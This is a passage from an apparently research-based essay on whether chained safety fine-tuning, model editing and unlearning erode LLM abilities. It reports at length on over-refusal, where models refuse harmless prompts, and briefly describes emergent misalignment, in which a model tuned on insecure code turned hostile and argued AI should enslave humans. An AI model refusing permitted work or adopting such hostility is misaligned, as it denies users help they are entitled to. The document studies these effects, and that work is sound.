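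Wang and colleagues' average score stayed level only because large gains on two tests, ToxiGen and HumanEval, offset many smaller losses. The average of the other nine tests fell from 60.9 to 58.7 and then to 58.3. ToxiGen also arguably measures safety more than helpfulness, yet Wang and colleagues conclude from the overall average that their method maintains helpfulness.

The HumanEval gain is suspicious because the model's score on MBPP, which also consists of short Python problems, fell by almost 7 points. A real improvement in programming should have raised both scores, so at least one of these changes probably reflects how the model formats its answers.

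Nearly all of the loss came in the first round. That is encouraging for developers who retrain from a fixed checkpoint, but it provides little evidence about updates applied one on top of another, because the second-round model was still only one update away from the original. The refusals may not have caused the loss, since Wang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the general chats alone. They also trained on XSTest, the usual test of over-refusal, so it can't measure whether their model refuses new harmless requests.

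*Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) tested three successive safety updates to Llama-2-7B-Chat, on drugs and weapons, then animal abuse, then misinformation, with 1,000 harmful examples for each. One method was gradient ascent, which trains a model to make harmful answers less likely without giving it anything to write instead. It reduced the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, from 6.01 to an average of 2.65 across the three steps. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a relative of DPO that uses only the rejected answers, reduced the score to an average of 2.88, and the model refused 99.5% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

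The paper's main experiment applied each method once and produced MT-Bench scores of 4.01 for gradient ascent and 5.62 for NPO. This suggests that the damage grew over the sequence, especially for NPO. However, the two experiments may have differed in other ways, and an average over three steps does not show when the loss occurred. The paper's own method, which merges a safety update with a second update against over-refusal, kept the score at 5.99.

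*MART* (2023) also found little damage over repeated rounds of safety fine-tuning. The developers added no helpfulness data, but helpfulness stayed relatively stable, which they attribute to their strict control over the quality of the training answers. So a few safety updates in a row can ruin a model or leave it nearly unharmed, just as a single update can.

### When later patches undo earlier ones

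Arif and colleagues ran another three-patch sequence, using a trained prefix instead of changing the weights. A language model first turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. The patch puts 50 extra embeddings before the prompt's own, and these need not correspond to real words. Training adjusts only these extra embeddings, using a safer model's answers as targets. The prefix can then affect how the model processes every later token, much as a written instruction would. For Llama-2-7B, the prefix contains about 200,000 trainable numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size.

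A single patch against toxic language did little harm to two of the three models. Llama-3-8B's toxic rate, on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, fell from 85.8% to 23.3%, while its MMLU score went from 66.0 to 65.9. Llama-2-7B lost 0.6 points on MMLU. But Aya-23-8B's score fell from 49.4 to 44.0 overall, and from 66 to 52 in computer security, one of the test's 57 subjects. Arif and colleagues point out that the patch also reduced toxicity most strongly in Aya-23, to 1.7%. Still, an ordinary written instruction to generate safe responses lowered this model's score by 3.2 points without making it any less toxic, so some of the loss may come from putting anything in front of the question.

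They then patched Llama-2-7B against toxicity, gender bias and harmful requests, in that order. They compared three methods: training one prefix on all three problems in turn, stacking separate prefixes, and averaging separate prefixes.

| Patches on Llama-2-7B | Toxic rate | Safe responses to harmful requests | Perplexity on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% | 3.6 |
| One prefix, trained three times | 85% | 94% | 10.3 |
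| Stacked prefixes | 93% | 100% | 11.4 |
| Averaged prefixes | 99% | 8% | 3.3 |

The toxicity patch alone cut the toxic rate to 43%. Training the same prefix on the other two risks raised the rate to 85%, which undid most of the benefit. Stacking was worse for toxicity. Averaging failed on all three risks, and the model answered harmful requests slightly more often than with no patch.

These results show that a later patch can erase an earlier one, but they do not show whether abilities erode, because Arif and colleagues did not measure MMLU over the sequence. They measured perplexity and took its rise as a sign of worse text, but perplexity is a poor measure of the quality of refusals. With the averaged prefixes, the model had the lowest perplexity in the table because it still complied with harmful requests, and compliant answers are apparently more predictable than refusals. In a separate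 test on Mistral-7B, a patch raised perplexity from 2.2 to 9.3, the same as for a model that had learned to refuse through ordinary fine-tuning.

Ordinary fine-tuning may not cause the same amount of forgetting. A prefix of fifty embeddings has little capacity for three policies, while a model's full weights have far more. But a prefix cannot permanently damage the model, since removing it restores the original.

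### The same two updates in a different order

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that whether a model keeps its general ability can depend on the order of two updates. One update taught models to decline questions they could not answer, such as questions about nonexistent people. The other taught them to refuse harmful requests. Each update adjusted all the weights. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent.

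| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 65.5 | 26.4 |
| Knowledge refusals only | 65.5 | 42.3 | 59.6 |
| Safety refusals only | 57.4 | 50.3 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8 | 66.6 | 15.2 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6 | 35.3 | 74.8 |
| Both datasets mixed together | 55.4 | 52.3 | 16.0 |

The two updates lowered the GSM8K score by 23 and 15 points when applied separately. Applied together, they lowered it by 30 points in one order and not at all in the other. Fixed effects that add up would give the same total in either order, so they cannot explain this result. The other two models followed the same pattern on MMLU. Qwen2.5-7B went from 69.0 to 70.5 with knowledge refusals first and to 61.5 with safety refusals first. Gemma-2-9B went from 71.2 to 69.6 with knowledge refusals first and to 60.3 with safety refusals first.

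Son and colleagues suggest that safety training broadly suppresses answering if it comes first. But the safety dataset also trains the model to answer harmless requests that look dangerous. A simpler explanation is that safety training can correct the excessive caution caused by training on knowledge refusals, but only if it comes after that training. This fits the finding that adding safety training after the knowledge refusals reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 59.6% to 15.2%.

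Some of the apparent loss of ability may also reflect refusals to answer. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the original Llama-3 declined to answer 17%, and the safety-then-knowledge version declined 50%.

For a developer with many patches, the contents of the last update probably matter more than which topic goes first. Mixing all the updates together isn't always the best choice. It worked better than chaining them in the four-update experiment by Morrison and colleagues, but here it reduced Llama-3's abilities more than the better of the two orders did.

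The same study suggests that different refusal patches overlap. Son and colleagues wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer, and measured how its internal activations differed between them. They then compared the average difference for knowledge refusals with the average for safety refusals. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, peaked at between 0.70 and 0.79 in the six models they tested. Overlapping activations do not prove that the weight changes overlap. But if two such different reasons for refusing share most of a mechanism, patches for two kinds of harmful request probably do too, so the assumption that their directions are unrelated looks optimistic.

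### Thousands of edited facts

Evidence on longer sequences of updates comes from model editing. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) changed up to 1,000 facts in a model, one after another. Their main method, ROME, picks a layer that seems to store facts and makes a small change to its weights so that a given prompt produces a new answer. Each edit concerned a different subject, so none should have affected another.

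The edits still interfered with one another. At first, nearly every new edit worked, but the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J gradually lost earlier edits and got worse at four language tasks, including judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Then, at some point between 100 and 1,000 edits, it suddenly lost almost all the earlier edits and could no longer do the tasks, and new edits stopped working.

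The gradual decline would be expected if small losses add up, but a single edit caused the collapse. On average, such "disabling edits" left the layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as normal edits did. A developer who checks the size of every update might therefore catch a disabling edit before release.

A model's general ability can also collapse without an obvious decline beforehand. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), Llama 3 received 20 rounds of 100 edits using MEMIT, a method that spreads each edit over several layers. Its general ability was stable in the early rounds, deteriorated quickly after round 10 and then collapsed almost completely. A test after 900 edits would have been misleadingly reassuring.

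Newer editing methods can make many more edits before the model degrades. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, traced the damage to overfitting on each new fact and to the edited weights growing ever larger. By stopping each edit earlier and limiting that growth, they made 10,000 edits with no loss on other tasks. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), older editors reduced language-task scores to nearly zero within about 4,000 edits. An editor that controls the size of the weights completed all 20,877 edits in the dataset, with a noticeable decline on one task.

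It also helps if each edit takes account of the earlier ones. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* derives upper limits on how far the weights can move. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits if the method ignores earlier edits, but only with the logarithm of that number if a penalty protects them. Going from 100 to 10,000 edits multiplies the first limit by 100 and the second by 2. If the weights moved as far as these limits allow, the damage under the quadratic model would grow by a factor of 10,000 in the first case and 4 in the second.

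The difference is smaller in practice because the limits loosen as the weights grow. One version of MEMIT with such a penalty still broke down at around 6,000 edits. *BetaEdit* (2026), which uses a different form of the penalty, reports that every editor it was added to remained effective through 10,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds similar stability in editors that rescale each change using statistics from earlier changes.

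Some models can also take more edits than others before they degrade. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) applied 15,000 edits to Llama 3 but stopped at 5,000 for Qwen2.5, because further edits made Qwen2.5 worse than its unedited version under every editing method tested.

The longest run of edits used fine-tuning, which researchers had long dismissed as a way to edit facts. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that earlier studies had used it badly, by training on each fact until the model learned it before moving to the next. Yang and colleagues instead made repeated passes over all the facts in small batches, and made 100,000 edits without sacrificing general abilities. Because this training returns to every fact on every pass, the edits are hardly sequential, so the result supports retraining on all patches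 together more than applying them one after another.

### Hundreds of deletions

Machine unlearning, which is meant to make a model forget specified material, is somewhat closer to safety patching. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) applied 300 successive deletion requests to models, covering personal information, copyrighted text and harmful content such as rumours. The reference model in the table learned only the material that the others were supposed to keep.

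| After 300 requests | Llama-3-8B, MMLU | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-14B, MMLU | Qwen3-14B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 66.0 | 58.8 | 80.0 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.4 | 0.0 | 45.3 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 58.4 | 50.8 | 72.1 | 57.9 |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 61.2 | 53.0 | 76.5 | 73.1 |
| ALKN | 62.2 | 57.1 | 77.4 | 74.7 |
| FIT | 65.6 | 57.0 | 79.2 | 74.3 |

FIT, the paper's own method, skips redundant requests, chooses a gentler or harsher algorithm for each of the rest, and updates only the most relevant quarter of the layers. It preserved almost all of Llama-3's ability. But on Qwen3-14B, every method, including FIT, lowered the GSM8K score by at least 10 points, which is somewhat at odds with the claim that FIT preserves strong performance. Spread over 300 requests, a 10-point loss averages about 0.03 points per request, far too little to detect in a test of one deletion.

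*SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning, puts the usual loss much higher, often well above 3% per request. At a 3% loss each time, a model would keep 54% of its original performance after 20 requests. The review notes that developers can avoid the problem by redoing all the deletions together whenever a new request arrives.

Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, explain why a sequence can cost more than the sum of its parts. They had a model unlearn five sets of facts about fictional people, either in sequence or each from the original weights, and matched how thoroughly it forgot them. The sequence did more damage per set, and the gap widened as it went on. The sets were similar, so by the time the model reached a later set, it had already partly forgotten it. That made the next update larger. The gradient of a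 log-probability is

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

and it tends to grow as the probability of the text in the denominator falls. A method that keeps pushing down text that is already improbable therefore takes bigger and bigger steps.

Their remedy, ALKN, adjusts the strength of each deletion and steers different requests toward changing different weights. According to *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), this is not enough as requests accumulate, because their effects can still overlap even when they change different weights.

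### How refusals differ from facts and deletions

The same equation implies the opposite for refusal training, where $y$ is the refusal and training raises its probability. If earlier patches have already made the model likely to refuse a new kind of request, the gradient is small and the new patch changes little. Overlap between patches could then make later ones less damaging, whereas in unlearning it made them more damaging. This benefit is limited because developers mostly patch requests that the model still answers. Even so, SFT on refusals has a natural stopping point, which gradient ascent lacks.

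Refusals also require a model to store less new information. Each edit by Gupta and colleagues had to store a separate answer, usually a false one that contradicted what the model had learned. A safety patch mostly extends an existing response to new requests. That should make it easier to learn but harder to contain, because a new answer about one city is unlikely to affect chemistry questions, whereas a refusal can spread to any request that resembles the target.

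A number of edits also can't be converted into a number of patches. An edit changes one fact in one or a few layers, while a patch may involve training on a thousand examples and adjusting every weight in the model. A collapse after 1,000 edits could correspond to far fewer patches, or to more patches than any developer would ever apply.

The second premise is therefore plausible for chained patches but unproven. Small losses can add up, but with a suitable method they can also stay small for thousands of updates. A developer could test this on their own model by comparing each patched version with the original as well as with the previous version. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a score near 66% has a sampling error of roughly 0.4 points. A loss of 0.02 points per patch would be too small to detect between consecutive versions, but a total loss of 12.5 points from the original would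 be obvious.

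## Refusal that spreads to harmless requests

Over-refusal is the most direct way for a safety patch to make a model less helpful. When a model refuses a harmless question, the user gets no help, even if the model could have answered well. Every refusal patch carries this risk because it trains the model to refuse, which is the wrong response to a harmless prompt.

### How a refusal reaches the wrong prompt

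Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents from an office. As in the bleach example, the model may learn too broad a rule and link refusal to harmless cues such as "filing cabinet", "office" or even "explain the steps", as well as to "break into" and "steal". Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these harmless cues refusal triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

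To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training prompt and keep everything else. The burglary prompt became a request to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. They also made three further versions, each less like the original. The last was a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office. Then they trained a version of Llama-3-8B from which other developers had removed the refusals.

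After training on refusals alone, the model refused all of the closest harmless prompts and 96% of the most distant ones. It refused so nearly everything that little can be learned from this run about which cues triggered refusals. In another run, where harmless examples had 80% of the weight in the loss, the model refused 71% of the closest prompts and 45% of the most distant ones, up from 4% and 2% before training. In the filing-cabinet example, the second rewording drops the word "legally", which ought to make the request look more suspicious. Yet the model refused fewer prompts at that level (64%) than at the closest, which suggests that it was responding to resemblance more than to apparent danger.

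Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the spread through gradients. In simplified form, if a developer trains on a harmful prompt $x$ with the refusal $r$, one small step of size $\eta$ changes the probability of the same refusal on another prompt $x'$ by

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(r\mid x') \approx \eta\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(r\mid x'),\ \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x)\big\rangle$$

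This is the earlier equation for conflicting gradients, with a second prompt in place of the reasoning loss. Refusal spreads from $x$ to $x'$ if similar weight changes would make the model refuse each prompt.

A safety patch might train a model to begin its reply to "How do I kill my neighbour?" with "I'm sorry". The update changes weights that respond to "my neighbour" and weights that respond to "How do I kill". Many of the latter also affect the reply to "How do I kill a Python process?", a routine question about stopping a program, so "I'm sorry" becomes more likely there too. Unless the patch includes a harmless use of "kill", nothing in its training data lowers that probability again.

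The change may stay hidden for several patches. Suppose the model starts with a 0.1% chance of refusing the Python question, and each patch adds 1.5 to the log-odds of refusal, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Over five patches the chance rises to 0.4%, 2%, 8%, 29% and 64%. A developer who looks only at the model's most likely reply would see no refusal until the fifth patch. Real patches would vary in strength, and harmless training examples would reduce refusal, but the calculation shows why finding no refusals after the third patch is weak evidence that refusal isn't spreading.

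Lu and colleagues saw a hidden rise of this kind while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals. In the early and middle parts of training, the model's refusal probability reached about 10% for normal prompts, such as one asking how a hurricane forms, even though its answers remained good. Their measure of refusal adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of opening phrases. Some of these, such as "No," and "It is not recommended to", could also begin a good answer to a question about mixing bleach and ammonia, but they are unlikely to begin a good answer about hurricanes.

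The researchers also estimated how strongly training on one prompt would affect another, using 25 prompts of each type. The estimated effect between harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful was strong from the start, and ordinary safety training did not weaken it. The measure captures the size of the effect but not its direction, so it cannot show by itself that refusals will rise.

Lu and colleagues provide better evidence by weakening the link. Before the safety training, they trained the lower layers to produce different activations for harmful prompts and for XSTest's 250 harmless ones. They tested the models on OR-Bench, a larger set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The extra stage reduced refusals from 66% to 29% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 41% to 15% for Llama-3-8B, and safety fell by only 1 or 2 points. Adding the same 250 prompts to the safety data instead left Qwen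 at 47% and Llama at 41%. However, the extra stage also lowered Llama-3-8B's scores by 2 to 6 points on each of five multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### Harmless examples close to the target

If models refuse harmless prompts because they share cues with harmful ones, the natural remedy is to train on harmless prompts that contain those cues. Xue and colleagues compared training on about 22,000 general instructions with training on 248 harmless prompts made from the harmful training data. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that the uncensored Llama-3 refused.

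| Test | Before training | General examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Database code (SQL-1K) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Harmless half of JailbreakBench | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| OR-Bench, hard prompts | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |

The matched examples did far better, although refusals did not fall below the starting level in any row here, contrary to the paper's statement. The model also complied with slightly more harmful requests after training with the matched examples, at 8.0% on one test compared with 1.4% after training with the general examples.

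The general examples are probably not as bad as they look in this table. An arithmetic problem has almost nothing in common with a burglary, so a model that refuses 96% of arithmetic problems has collapsed into refusing almost anything. Lu and colleagues used the same source of general instructions, with a thousand refusals, and saw nothing like this. The weight given to the refusals, or some other training setting, is a more likely cause than the general examples themselves.

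A different comparison avoids this problem. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched examples with looser rewordings, refusals of everyday chat rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, while compliance with harmful requests fell from 8% to about 4%. Closeness to the target therefore matters, and for the bleach patch, a question about which cleaning products never to mix should do more to prevent needless refusals than any number of poems.

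Refusals spread less widely with reinforcement learning. With the general examples, the model still answered every arithmetic problem and refused only 6.7% of everyday chat, but it refused 98.5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. A developer who tested it only on ordinary tasks would have seen little damage.

### Checkpoint by checkpoint

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, measured how fast refusal spreads during a single safety update. They fine-tuned all the weights of five models that handle Arabic and tested them on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful human-written prompts. In some runs they trained only on refusals, and in others on a mix of 70% helpful answers and 30% refusals, with 32 examples per step. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

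| Model | Before | Refusals only, step 5 | Step 10 | Step 30 | Step 100 | Mixed, step 50 | Mixed, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 19.3 | 30.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 39.9 | 19.5 |
| Fanar-9B | 29.2 | 46.3 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 97.1 | 13.2 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.4 | 26.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 35.1 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 | 9.5 | 15.7 | 82.8 | 93.7 | 24.6 | 35.6 |
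| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 9.4 | 18.4 | 85.4 | 94.9 | 26.1 | 32.6 |

Between steps 5 and 10, another 160 examples took three of the models from refusing fewer than half of the harmless prompts to refusing almost all of them. We would expect such a jump from the log-odds calculation, because steady increases in the log-odds of refusal barely change the refusal rate at first, then cause many prompts to be refused at about the same time.

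Mixing in helpful answers prevented the collapse, but the update still changed how often models refused harmless prompts, and the direction of the change depended on the model. Llama-3 and both Qwen models ended up refusing between three and four times as many harmless prompts as before. Even when refusals made up only 5% of the data, their refusal rates on harmless prompts more than doubled. Fanar, which had started out the most cautious, refused less than half as many harmless prompts by the last checkpoint of the 70/30 run, while its refusals of harmful prompts rose from 75% to 88%.

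For some models, stopping early worked about as well as mixing in helpful answers. After ten steps on refusals alone, Qwen2.5-7B refused 92.0% of harmful prompts and 18.4% of harmless ones. The best mixed run that Zbib and colleagues selected for it reached 92.4% and 18.6%. The helpful answers apparently did little to help this model tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and mainly kept its refusals from continuing to rise. This fits the findings on matched examples, since the helpful answers were to general instructions rather than to prompts that closely resembled the harmful ones. Mixing did help ALLaM, lowering its refusal of harmless prompts from 30.0% to 16.5% at the same 92.3% refusal of harmful ones. Early stopping is also risky, since five more steps were enough to ruin Llama-3.

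Zbib and colleagues followed the mixed training with a second update, DPO on 20,000 pairs, half of which taught the model to prefer a helpful answer to a refusal on harmless prompts. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 18.6% to 13.7% in Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 22.0% to 31.3% in Llama-3. The Llama-3 result is some evidence for the second premise, that side effects add up, but it comes from one model and only two updates.

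### Emergent misalignment as an analogy

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of narrow training with broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect in much smaller models by training them on bad medical advice.

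These experiments show that training on a narrow topic can have broad effects. They are only an analogy for refusal patches, because the training rewarded harmful behaviour and what spread was more harmful behaviour. A refusal patch trains the opposite habit, and the Arabic runs test more directly whether that habit spreads. The security-class result suggests that developers could try training on refusals that explain what is wrong with a request. If the stated reason for an answer affects what a model learns from it, these refusals might spread less than a stock apology.

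### What XSTest and OR-Bench measure

XSTest contains harmless prompts written by hand and checked by experts. Many use a dangerous-sounding word in an innocent sense. OR-Bench is larger, with 80,000 prompts that language models generated and checked to be harmless. Most researchers use a subset of about 1,300 that even strong models tend to refuse. Both benchmarks score a model by the share of prompts it refuses, and many teams count refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

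The measured refusal rate depends heavily on the test. After ordinary safety training, Lu and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B model refused 34% of XSTest's harmless prompts, 66% of OR-Bench's and 13% of OKTest's. A single figure, such as Phi-3-small's 26% on XSTest, is therefore a poor guide to how often users will be refused. Training on a test's prompts also inflates the score. After the separation stage, which used XSTest's prompts, Lu and colleagues' smallest model answered 98% of them but only 83% of OR-Bench's.

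Refusals are hard to count accurately. When Zbib and colleagues had two people label 300 responses, they agreed on whether a response was a refusal only 89% of the time. On a balanced part of that sample, models refused 16.7% of harmless prompts according to the automatic judge and 23.3% according to the final human labels. A keyword search would also miss an answer that politely avoids the question.

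Both tests also leave out most of the ways people write. Llama-3-8B, before any extra training, refused 16% of a set of harmless prompts in standard Arabic and 50% of the same prompts in Arabizi, which spells Arabic in Latin letters. And a fixed test contains few prompts close to any particular patch. After the bleach patch, a model could get full marks on XSTest even if it now refused to help anyone who had just inhaled chloramine. A developer could make a more relevant test by rewriting each patch's harmful prompts into harmless ones, as Xue and colleagues did.

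### Do newer frontier models refuse more?

Anthropic's published figures show far less over-refusal than these experiments do. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reruns the same tests on several recent models, with prompts in seven languages. The harmless prompts are about sensitive subjects. "Model alone" means without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product puts before the user's message), and claude.ai is Anthropic's consumer product.

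| Model | Harmless refused, model alone | Harmless refused, claude.ai | Safe responses to harmful requests, model alone | Safe responses, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.9% | 99.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.3% | 98.5% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.7% | 99.5% |

In these results, over-refusal does not increase from one release to the next. But they compare different models rather than one model after successive patches, and Anthropic chose the prompts. A test on which a model scores 0% for over-refusal is also too easy to reveal small changes. Over-refusal can still rise on harder cases. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

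Fable 5.1's lower score on harmful requests came mostly from questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case, it would not give an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades these answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use, so some of the apparent decline in safety may be a side effect of refusing less.

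*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains its models to give partial answers, a method it introduced with GPT-5. Refusal training teaches a model to decide whether to answer a prompt at all. Safe-completion training scores the answer itself, multiplying a score for helpfulness by a score for safety. A dangerous answer scores low however useful it is, and a bare refusal scores lower than a safe, helpful answer. OpenAI reported that models trained this way were both more helpful and safer on questions with harmless as well as harmful uses.

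This should weaken refusal triggers, because the model no longer learns to give the same stock reply to every prompt that resembles a harmful one. It could also make the problem harder to detect. A model that learns to be vague about dangerous chemistry might become vague about harmless chemistry too, and a test that counts refusals would miss this.

### Why user complaints cannot settle the matter

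In July 2026 the technology writer Andrew Grush complained in *I used to love Claude* that Claude had become harder to work with (Grush, 2026). He had asked Sonnet 5 for help with a story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on religious claims. The model kept refusing, but it complied when he entered the same prompts in a new conversation. Grush suspected that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards.

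The weights presumably did not change between the two conversations. A model samples its replies, so it can refuse a prompt 30% of the time and answer it the rest. A user who sees a refusal for the first time may well blame the latest update. A patch might have raised the refusal rate from 5% to 30%, but one refusal is not enough evidence to tell.

Anthropic can also change a product's behaviour without changing the model's weights. The claude.ai system prompt raised Fable 5's refusals of harmless prompts from 0.01% to 0.59% (see the table above). After Fable 5 gave worse responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, the company largely dealt with the problem by editing that prompt.

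External filters can have a much larger effect. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, outside testers found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of tasks in one set of benchmarks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Another company reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable, so two customers can get different refusals from identical weights.

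To find out whether a patch caused a refusal, someone has to send the same prompts many times to the old and new weights, with the same system prompt and no filters. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public, but usually only the developer can do it with a commercial chatbot.

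## Knowledge that is lost and knowledge that is withheld

A model might be able to name the toxic gas that bleach and ammonia give off, then fail to name it after a safety patch. The patch may have damaged the model's stored knowledge of the reaction, or the model may still have that knowledge but no longer produce it in an answer. The two cases look the same in a single conversation, but only the first would show that patches destroy knowledge as well as suppress answers.

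### Telling the two apart

Loss and withholding predict different results in at least three tests.

| Test after the patch | If the model withholds knowledge | If it has lost knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on questions it still answers | About the same | Lower |
| The same question in another format | Often right | Wrong in every format |
| Brief retraining on similar questions | Accuracy returns, even on questions left out of the retraining | Only the retrained questions improve |

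The first test measures refusal rate and accuracy separately, because an overall score combines them. If a model refuses a share $r$ of questions and answers a share $a$ of the rest correctly, it answers $(1-r)a$ of all questions correctly. A patch that raises $r$ from 5% to 30% and leaves $a$ at 80% cuts correct answers from 76% to 56%, even though no knowledge was lost.

But $a$ can be misleading if the model refuses hard questions more often than easy ones. Suppose a model gets 90% of 50 easy questions right and 50% of 50 hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 70%. If a patch makes it refuse 30 of the hard questions, its accuracy on the rest rises to 79%, even though it has learned nothing. A rise like that could mask a real loss, so the comparison should use only questions that the model answers both before and after the patch.

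*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that recent frontier models failed to recall 26–34% of the tested facts when they answered directly, but only 11–12% when they reasoned first. Most of GPT-5.2's errors were on facts it had stored. Safety patches did not cause these failures, but a patch that makes a model reason less would probably also make it recall less. DirectRefusal, for example, seems to have taught models to stop reasoning.

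None of these tests is conclusive. According to *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), the ideal comparison would be a model trained from scratch on text that never mentions the fact, but training one is far too expensive. Researchers also define erased knowledge differently. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt can recover it, even when light fine-tuning can. For judging damage from patches, the fine-tuning test seems more useful, since a developer can always fine-tune the model again.

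### Cultural knowledge behind a refusal

The most direct evidence on whether safety training removes knowledge comes from questions about social attitudes. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked 26 models 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They sorted the questions into 47 benign ones, such as the importance of family, 788 moderately value-laden ones, and 29 on subjects that safety training often targets, including domestic violence and the acceptance of gay people. They scored each answer by its distance from the average response in the country:

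$$1-\frac{|\hat y-y_{\text{human}}|}{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}$$

On a scale from 1 to 4, a model that answers 2 where the national average is 2.6 scores 0.8.

OLMo-3-32B was especially useful because its developers released a copy from each stage of training. The table covers the 29 sensitive questions.

| Stage | Refused | Score on answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 |
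| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Between SFT and the final model, refusals nearly quadrupled while the score on answered questions rose. The score could have risen because the model refused the hard questions. But when Zahraei and colleagues compared only questions that the smaller OLMo-3-7B answered at every stage, its score still rose from 0.513 for the base model to 0.581 after DPO.

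They also measured the probabilities that a model gave to the permitted responses at the point where it began a refusal. On sensitive questions, the answers recovered this way scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely. They call this an "alignment veto", meaning that the model has formed a reasonable answer but training blocks it.

The gap is small and is between different questions. It disappeared when the team widened the sensitive group to 222 questions. But even if the hidden answers were only as good as the open ones, that would show that the models had not lost the knowledge.

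Experiments on the models' internal activations are more convincing. Strengthening or removing a direction in the activations associated with refusal moved the refusal rate anywhere between 0% and 100%. With the direction removed, the model gave the answer that its hidden probabilities had favoured. Another test used questions that the model would answer about one country but not another. Copying activations from the prompt it answered into the one it didn't changed the model's decision in 42 of 48 cases, while copying them the other way changed it in only 7. This test covered just 8 of the 29 questions, in one model.

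On 9 of the 29 questions, mostly about gender equality, models answered readily rather than refusing, but got the national view wrong. Safety training probably did not cause these errors, since average scores on the sensitive questions rose from about 0.48 in base models to 0.66 in fully trained ones.

These results are evidence against the knowledge part of the third premise, but they concern opinions rather than facts, and whole training stages rather than patches. The stages also taught the models much besides refusal, so a gain from better instruction-following could have masked some loss of knowledge.

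### Why a steady MMLU score proves little

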